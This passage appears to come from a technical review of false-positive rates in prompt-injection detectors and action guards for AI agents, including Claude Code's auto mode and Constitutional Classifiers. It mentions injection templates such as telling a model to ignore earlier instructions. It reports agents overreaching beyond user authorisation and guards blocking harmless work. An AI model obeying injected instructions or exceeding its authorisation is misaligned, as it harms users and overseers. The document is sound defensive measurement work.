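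Operators often look at several thresholds before choosing one. The guarantee from Tong and colleagues applies to a k chosen by a rule fixed in advance, so an operator who tries many values needs a limit on the false-positive rate that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues provide such a limit by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

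The other problem is controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. Given a batch of m inputs and a target rate q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q on average over calibration samples.

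When attacks are rare, the procedure needs many benign calibration examples. To flag ten inputs in a batch of 100,000 with a target of 50%, it needs ten p-values of 0.00005 or less. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration examples is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs at least 19,999 of them, however good the detector is.

A low p-value means an input scored unusually high compared with the calibration sample. A new kind of harmless email can score just as high as an attack, so conformal tests don't protect against benign shift.

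### How many benign examples a claim needs

After setting a threshold, the operator can test it on fresh benign examples. If the true FPR is F and the examples are independent, the chance of no false alarms among n of them is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for F gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A detector that flags none of the 339 prompts in NotInject could therefore still have an FPR of 0.9% on prompts of that kind. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms, and more if there are any:

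| False alarms observed | 95% upper limit with 3,000 examples | Examples needed to support an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.57% | about 17,000 |

These numbers are too optimistic if the examples come in groups. Prompts from one session often share a topic, a user and a format, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to wrongly flag the others. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 150 sessions of 20 prompts each, and the correlation between the detector's errors within a session is ρ. The sample then gives about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 19ρ) independent prompts. With ρ = 0.5, that is about 286 prompts, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate after no false alarms rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

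Agents have the same problem because one task produces several tool outputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for 97 simulated tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, without attacks, and collected 339 harmless outputs. The detector Horizon-Labs flagged none of them. The upper limit on its FPR is 0.9% if the outputs are independent, but about 3% if each task counts as one observation.

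Operators can avoid most of this error by sampling one input per session. If they keep whole sessions, they should put each session entirely in the calibration set or entirely in the test set. They can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole sessions, as Liu did with tasks. This doesn't help when there are no false alarms, because every resample will also have none.

### Adjusting for traffic that has changed

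An operator may have plenty of old benign examples but few new ones. If only the mix of benign traffic has changed, the operator can estimate the new FPR from the old examples by giving each a weight w(x), the frequency of x in the new benign traffic divided by its frequency in the old. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the flagged examples divided by n, the total number of old benign examples.

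In the earlier phishing example, employees' questions about suspicious emails rose from 2% to 20% of benign traffic. Each question in the old traffic therefore gets a weight of 10, and every other benign message gets a weight of about 0.82. Applying these weights to the false alarms on the old traffic gives the correct new FPR of 2.8%.

Reweighting works only if every kind of new benign input occurs in the old sample and the weights are accurate. In the phishing example, the operator only has to count the messages in two categories, though the messages within each category must be as easy to classify as before. Estimating weights for whole emails or documents is much harder, and unnoticed attacks in the new traffic can distort them. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. A sample of 1,000 old messages contains only about 20 questions, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as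 one from roughly 380 unweighted messages.

Kalan and colleagues studied the harder case where both attacks and benign inputs change. Earlier work by Kalan and Kpotufe assumed that only the attacks change, so benign examples from both the old and new traffic could help control the FPR. When the benign traffic also changes, a detector that meets the FPR limit on the old traffic may exceed it on the new traffic.

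Their procedure therefore requires labelled attacks and benign examples from the new traffic. It first keeps the classifiers that roughly meet the FPR limit on the new benign examples and miss few of the new attacks. It then uses the old benign examples to discard classifiers that are likely to raise more false alarms, and the old attacks to help choose among the rest. They prove that, with high probability, the FPR will exceed the limit by at most a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new benign examples. The old data can improve this result if they are relevant, and otherwise leave the guarantee about as good as one from the new data alone.

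The theorem applies only when the margin is less than 7/16 of the FPR limit, which requires a very large sample. With the published formula for the margin and 95% confidence, a limit of 1% would require more than two million new benign examples, and a limit of 10% would require more than 21,000.

The theorem didn't cover Kalan and colleagues' experiments because they used a limit of 10% with only 40 new examples of each class. The task was to detect heavy rain at one location with the help of data from another. When the other location was informative, the procedure kept the controlled error close to 10%, while training only on the 40 new examples of each class exceeded the limit by more. This is encouraging, but an operator who only needs a threshold for an existing detector can use Tong and colleagues' method to get a guarantee from 299 new benign examples.

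### Estimating the rate from unlabelled traffic

Operators always know how many alarms their detector raises, even if nobody has labelled the traffic. Let u be the alarm rate, b the base rate, D the detection rate and F the FPR. Alarms come from either attacks or benign inputs, so

u = bD + (1 − b)F, and therefore F = (u − bD)/(1 − b).

If the detector flags 1.2% of traffic and catches 90% of attacks, which make up 0.1% of traffic, its false-positive rate is (1.2% − 0.09%)/0.999, or about 1.1%.

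The detection rate is often uncertain. For example, *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, reports a detection rate of 0.61 on 84 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.71. With a base rate of 0.1% and an alarm rate of 1.2%, the estimated FPR varies by only 0.02 percentage points across that interval. With a base rate of 1%, it varies by 0.2 points.

An operator who knows nothing about the detection rate can still set D to 1 and then to 0 to find the lowest and highest possible FPR:

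| Alarm rate | Base rate | Possible FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.10% to 1.20% |
| 1.2% | 1% | 0.20% to 1.21% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% to 0.10% |

The alarm rate is at least as high as the FPR whenever the detector flags at least as large a share of attacks as of benign inputs. This may not hold if attackers have learned to evade the detector, or on an unfamiliar network like WUSTL, where Hakim and colleagues' models flagged benign records more often than attacks. But the FPR can never exceed u/(1 − b), where u is the alarm rate and b is the share of inputs that are attacks, so the alarm rate can only slightly understate the FPR when attacks are rare.

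A more precise method is to have someone label a random sample of the alarms. If 1.2% of traffic raises an alarm, 99.9% of traffic is benign, and 92.5% of the sampled alarms are false, the FPR is 0.925 × 1.2%/0.999, or about 1.1%. This method doesn't require an estimate of the detection rate, and nobody has to label the 98.8% of traffic that raised no alarm.

Unlabelled traffic is riskier as a calibration sample. Attacks in it tend to score high, which raises the threshold. The FPR then falls below its target, but the detector misses more attacks. If an operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of logged traffic and 1% of that traffic is attacks, the detector can catch at most a tenth of the attacks, even if it ranks every attack above every benign input. In the Gaussian example, a threshold set on a clean sample would detect 46% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, while one set on the contaminated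 sample detects about 10%.

The operator can remove most of these attacks by reviewing the highest-scoring examples, since only they affect the threshold. Removing harmless examples by mistake would make the threshold too low, and prompt injections can be hard to tell apart from harmless text. *PIShield* (2025) describes the line between harmless and injected instructions in a document as often ambiguous.

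### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield, a benchmark and a detector, for use at thresholds that give low false-positive rates. They divide requests to a language model into conversational traffic, where a person types directly to a chatbot, and application traffic, where a program combines its own instruction with outside text. They treat all conversational requests as benign, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. A detector inside one application may receive only application traffic, but one run by a model provider has to handle both kinds.

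This division leaves out some cases, such as a chatbot user pasting in an email that contains an injection. The benchmark also doesn't cover multi-turn conversations or models that call tools.

The benchmark keeps whole collections out of training. For example, its training chats include UltraChat, and its test chats include LMSYS. The training and test attacks use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction, but both include the same four attack templates, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or pretending that the original task is finished. The test is therefore stricter for benign traffic than for attacks.

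The table gives the share of attacks detected at each FPR on about 24,000 test examples:

| Detector | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
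| ProtectAI v1 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the zeros occur because so many benign examples received the maximum score that no threshold below 1.0 gave the required FPR. The smaller PromptShield detector has the same underlying model as InjecGuard but caught twice as many attacks at an FPR of 1%, so its training data probably accounts for much of the improvement. That data also resembled the test more closely than InjecGuard's did, because it used the same attack templates as the test.

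Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, both for their own detector and for those they compared it with. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The results at the lowest FPR, 0.05%, are also uncertain because that rate corresponds to at most 12 benign test examples. At that FPR, the larger detector caught 50.7% of attacks after training on 5,000 examples and 47.5% after training on 20,000, although more training data improved its results at an FPR of 1%.

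In another experiment they set thresholds on application traffic and kept them for chat. They compared a detector trained on both kinds of traffic with one trained only on application traffic:

| FPR on application traffic | FPR on chat, trained on both | FPR on chat, trained on applications only | Attacks detected, trained on both | Attacks detected, trained on applications only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
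| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% | 53.7% | 70.9% |

The detector that had never trained on chat raised more than six times as many false alarms on chat as intended when its threshold was set for a 0.05% false-positive rate (FPR). Training on chat removed almost all of this excess but reduced detection in applications by 17 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues' conclusion that chat data don't greatly affect performance on application traffic holds at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.05%. A provider that can distinguish chat requests from application requests could calibrate a separate threshold for each.

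### Later tests of PromptShield's rivals

Liu later tested fifteen released detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on the emails, tables and code of BIPIA. They included several of the detectors that Jacob and colleagues had tested, but not PromptShield's own. InjecGuard appears as PIGuard, which gave the same scores. These are the detection rates at an FPR of 1% in both studies:

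| Detector | PromptShield benchmark | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard (PIGuard) | 20.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard's result on BIPIA is unusually high because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Newer detectors did much better on tool outputs. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 caught 69.4% of attacks in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on inputs like those agents receive, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench.

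Liu also set each threshold on the same benign examples used for testing. The main AgentDojo comparison had 585 benign examples, but judging from the counts, these were 195 outputs repeated for three kinds of attack. One or two distinct outputs therefore determined each threshold for a 1% FPR. If a threshold is set at the second-highest of 195 independent benign scores, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true FPR is about 2.4%.

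At the detectors' default thresholds, FPRs on tool outputs ranged from 0% to 93.1%, and ranking the detectors by FPR gave a fairly similar order in the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. FPRs on ordinary text predicted FPRs on tool outputs poorly. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench.

Formatting alone also changed the rates. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection at the same threshold. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each input, and its FPR on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled the inputs as tool results instead of "other". An operator who changes how an application formats or labels its inputs therefore has to recalibrate the detector, even if the users and their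 tasks stay the same.

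## Classifiers that guard deployed language-model agents

Most of the guards described so far were trained on short texts, such as prompts and emails, but a guard for an agent has to handle very different material. Agents use tool schemas, which describe each tool and the arguments it accepts, and Fomin notes that some released guards can't read these at all. An agent that writes software may also read thousands of lines of code in which words such as "kill" and "override" have ordinary technical meanings.

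Retrieved documents often contain legitimate instructions. An installation guide may include a command to download and run a script, and so may a prompt injection. The agent's context also grows with every step, so a guard that reads all of it receives inputs much longer than a chat message.

A guard may also lack the information it needs to tell a harmless action from a harmful one. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can remove only files that the build can recreate in one project and the source code in another. A guard that reads only the command must treat both cases alike, so on such pairs its detection rate equals its false-positive rate.

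### Many checks in one task

A guard may check dozens of an agent's actions in one task. If each check has a false-positive rate of F and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

| FPR per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18% | 55% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | nearly 100% |

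Dependence between the errors changes how many tasks have false alarms, but not the average number of false alarms per task. At an FPR of 0.4%, 50 checks per task produce an average of 0.2 false alarms. If no task ever had more than one, 20% of tasks would have a false alarm. If all 50 checks in a task always gave the same result, only 0.4% of tasks would have false alarms, but each of those would have 50.

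Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because the actions in one task share a user, a project and a purpose. Suppose 2% of tasks involve work that the guard often misclassifies as an attack, such as managing a company's servers, and that its FPR is 20% on those tasks and 0% on all others. Its overall FPR is still 0.4%. Only about 2% of tasks would have false alarms, with an average of ten per affected task. The people who manage the servers might find the guard unusable even though most users would never notice it.

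### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally required the user's permission to do so. Users accepted 93% of permission requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a language model, instead of the user, to approve or deny these actions.

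Auto mode has two guards. The first is a probe that scans tool outputs for prompt injections. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but doesn't remove the output. The second, the transcript classifier, checks actions before the agent carries them out and looks for any that go beyond what the user authorised, whether because of an injection or because the agent was overeager.

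The agent can read and search files without a classifier check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because users can review and reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier unless a narrow rule in the user's settings already allows them.

The classifier works in two stages:

1. A language model reads the transcript and answers yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
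2. If the answer is to block, the model reads the same transcript again and reasons about it before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if this second decision is also to block.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action, and the tool outputs, which might contain injections. In testing, a version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool outputs, the classifier can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel a user's job looked up the job number or made it up.

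Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The intervals in the table assume that the actions are independent.

| Test | After stage one | After both stages | 95% interval after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

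The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct alarms on the real cases of overreach. This is a good trade for long tasks, because almost every task with 50 checks would have a false alarm if the first stage were used alone.

The 17% figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and it may be too low. Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

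When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic says that a false alarm therefore leads to one retry, and that the agent usually finds another path. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row during 50 checks is about 3 in a million at an FPR of 0.4%, so this limit has almost no effect. In the tasks with an FPR of 20%, the chance is about 27%. An agent that keeps trying similar commands after a block could reach the limit sooner.

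### Where the 0.4% figure comes from

Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 tool calls were harmless. If it assumed they were, the 0.4% is the share of all calls that were blocked, which is higher than the false-positive rate if any of the blocks were correct. For example, if eight of the 40 blocks were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 0.32%.

Which calls were counted could matter more. Anthropic describes the 10,000 as actual Claude Code tool calls and says it evaluated the full pipeline, but it doesn't say whether they include calls that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the FPR among the calls the classifier checked would be 0.8%, and 50 such checks would produce at least one false alarm 33% of the time. Anyone using the 0.4% to predict false alarms over a whole task needs to know whether it applies to all tool calls or only to those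 the classifier checks.

The calls were also grouped into sessions, so the interval of 0.3% to 0.5% is probably too narrow. If there were 200 sessions of 50 calls each, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same session, the sample would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent calls, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

All of the calls came from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from that of customers. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. Customers can add their own web domains, storage and internal services to the trusted list, but until they do, the classifier may flag routine uploads to those destinations as leaks.

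Customers can also change the classifier's rules. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, some teams made the classifier more permissive and others made it stricter (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The company's platform engineering manager told it not to approve messages to other people. If he then asks the agent to send a harmless Slack message and the classifier blocks it, the block is a false positive if his request defines what is allowed, but not if his rule does. Two customers with identical traffic could therefore have different false-positive rates.

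### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about their targets. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when the job list also includes other people's jobs with similar names. The other requests were to delete old code branches or stored files, or to restart faulty services. The researchers decided in advance which targets the user had authorised, then had a language model judge each action against those targets. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

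The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it checked, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 31.9%. If the actions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 22% to 44%. The agent also made 42 harmless file edits that the classifier didn't check. Including those edits in the total lowers the FPR to 19.8%, although the number of false alarms is the same.

The classifier also blocked only 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked (29.7%), so overall it was no more likely to block an unsafe action than a harmless one. But the results differed widely between tasks. Among the actions for cancelling jobs, including file edits, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 harmless ones, which is much better than chance. For restarting services, it blocked only 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 harmless ones.

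Auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk settings, such as a queue of test jobs, and 34.8% in high-risk settings, such as a production queue. Some extra caution is reasonable in high-risk settings, but people who work mainly on production systems can expect more false alarms than the average user.

Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so they don't regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's. Real traffic is probably a mixture of easy and ambiguous actions. If 5% of the harmless actions that the classifier checks resemble those in Ji and colleagues' tests, and the classifier blocks 0.4% of the rest, its overall FPR is about 2.0%. If errors are independent, 50 checks of harmless actions would produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time.

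### Evidence from August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but sessions launched through the Agent SDK, a kit for building other programs on Claude Code, did not.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives new evidence about detecting dangerous actions but no new false-positive rate. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task in which the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than people who have got used to clicking "approve". But because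 the experiment compares only detection rates, a guard that blocked every command, including safe ones, would have scored 100%.

According to the same announcement, users reject 3% of permission requests in Claude Code. If dangerous requests are rare, most of these rejections concern harmless actions, so the users' FPR may be close to 3%. But some users may have changed their minds, and the requests they see differ from the calls in Anthropic's test of auto mode.

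Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the kinds of work they did may explain part of the gap.

The classifier has changed since the test that produced the 0.4% figure. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. It now receives more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work, and it has new rules about sharing data.

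These changes could raise or lower the FPR. With information that a repository is private, the classifier might approve an upload that it would once have blocked, but the new rules might make it block other harmless uploads. The classifier should also now never approve certain actions, including sending secrets or code to outside services. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

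At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, so at most about 10% could have had a false alarm. Vorwerck calls the block rate evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work, but Gusto didn't report how many of the blocks were correct. The 10% limit is lower than the 18% expected for 50 independent checks at an FPR of 0.4%, but Gusto's sessions may have had fewer checks, or its false alarms may have been concentrated in a few sessions.

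Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This benefits users, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because the user isn't interrupted when auto mode wrongly blocks an action and the agent finds another way.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also trained classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike auto mode's classifier, which follows written instructions, these learned from labelled examples that were largely synthetic. They protect chats more than agents, but Anthropic measured their refusals on real traffic, so the results show how well classifiers trained this way can work in use.

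In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers made that data starting from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also included a pool of harmless text, none of it from Anthropic users' conversations.

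The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's chat service. The researchers had focused mainly on stopping attacks and considered this rate impractical. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, increased the variety of the synthetic examples and reset the thresholds. With the same constitution, the new version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the chat service. The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of each one isn't clear.

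The increase of 0.38 percentage points mentioned earlier came from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers set its thresholds on public prompts, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and an FPR of up to 5% on single-turn ones. The increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions from WildChat, so a chemistry teacher would probably get more false alarms than the average user.

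The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), measured how refusal rates changed between public data and real traffic. The researchers set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured refusals of real queries in the first week of use:

| System | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|
| Older design, with separate guards for requests and answers | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads the request and the answer together | 0.038% |
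| A small guard that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 0.036% |

In the system with a small and a large guard, the 0.1% applied to the large one when it ran alone.

All three systems refused a smaller share of real traffic than of WildChat, so this shift in benign traffic was favourable. This may be partly because WildChat contains more genuine attempts to get forbidden content.

The final system begins with a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. The system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores. During a month of testing on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. This figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate may be lower.

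The researchers compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the new design can't explain the whole difference, because their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The two figures may also measure different things, since the 0.38 points came from a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If refusals were independent, a guard that refused 0.05% of queries would refuse at least one query in about 0.4% of eight-query conversations.

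A longer answer also carries a greater risk of a false alarm, because the final system's probe scores each token as Claude writes, and each score is another chance to exceed the threshold by accident. To reduce this risk, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, and the probe keeps a running average in use, so one unusual token has less effect. They also gave more weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which penalises it heavily for a confident mistake anywhere in a harmless exchange.

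The comparison of probe designs used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, but an agent's task can be much longer. The probe alone also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifier, although both had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A test on scientific agents with long contexts would therefore be useful.

### What false alarms cost in completed tasks

The damage from a false alarm on a tool output depends on what the guard does next. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. At that rate, if a guard withheld every output it flagged and its errors were independent, about 66% of harmless tasks with three outputs would lose at least one. Auto mode's probe adds a warning but leaves the output in place, so the agent can still use it. Anthropic doesn't report this probe's false-positive rate or how often its warnings cause an agent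 to ignore something useful.

Ji and colleagues ran the same model on their 128 requests with and without auto mode, a guard that blocks actions. With auto mode on, the share of requests completed safely rose from 29.7% to 32.8%. Requests to restart services accounted for 13 of the 22 false alarms, yet safe completions of those requests rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. An agent can therefore often recover from a false alarm, as Anthropic claims. Safe completions of requests to delete stored files fell from seven to six, too small a change to mean much.

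Wu and colleagues found greater disruption to legitimate work. They used SABER, a benchmark of 682 software tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a reasonable request can cause harm. They also built pairs of tasks with the same request, files and command. In one task of each pair, a tool secretly deletes or overwrites something, while in the other it is harmless. This is like pairing a clean text with an attacked copy. For the 102 harmless tasks in these pairs, the last column of the table gives the share in which the guard blocked the command needed to finish the task.

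| Guard | SABER tasks completed safely | SABER tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 19.7% | none |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 53.1% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 52.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Caper, the researchers' own guard | 48.6% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| CARE | 47.9% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 44.7% | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| Auto mode | 44.0% | 14.8% | 3.9% |

Every guard reduced the agent's rate of safe task completion by between 4 and 13 percentage points. TS-Guard had a particularly poor trade-off, lowering safe completions by 12.7 points and harm by only 0.9.

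False alarms can't account for all of these losses, because a guard may correctly block a dangerous step and the agent may then give up instead of finding a safe one. Each task also ran only once per guard, so chance may have affected the results. The share of twins a guard blocked was a poor predictor of its loss on SABER, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b blocked the most twins but lost the fewest completions.

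The result for auto mode needs further caution. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as its classifier and a model from another developer as the agent, so they didn't test the product in its usual form. They also ran it inside Claude Code, while most of the other guards ran in SABER's own software. When they ran Caper inside Claude Code, it completed 45.5% of tasks safely, only 1.5 points more than auto mode. Much of the apparent drop in performance with auto mode may therefore come from Claude Code or its combination with this agent.

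Auto mode blocked four of the 102 twins (3.9%). If the twins were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.5% to 10%, but the researchers made them from only 13 projects, so the real uncertainty is greater. The 3.9% is a rate per task, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4% per tool call.

Caper reduced false alarms by giving the guard, a language model, a short report of each command's effects. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records what happens. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. When the model received the conversation and the command but not the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands.

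Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins, apparently because it remained unsure what the command would do. The report removed much of that uncertainty, and the typical decision took about three seconds either way.

This method works only when the guard can undo what it has tried. Caper turns off network access during the trial run, since it can't take back data that has left the computer. It also checks only shell commands, so it can't reduce false alarms on emails or web pages that an agent reads.
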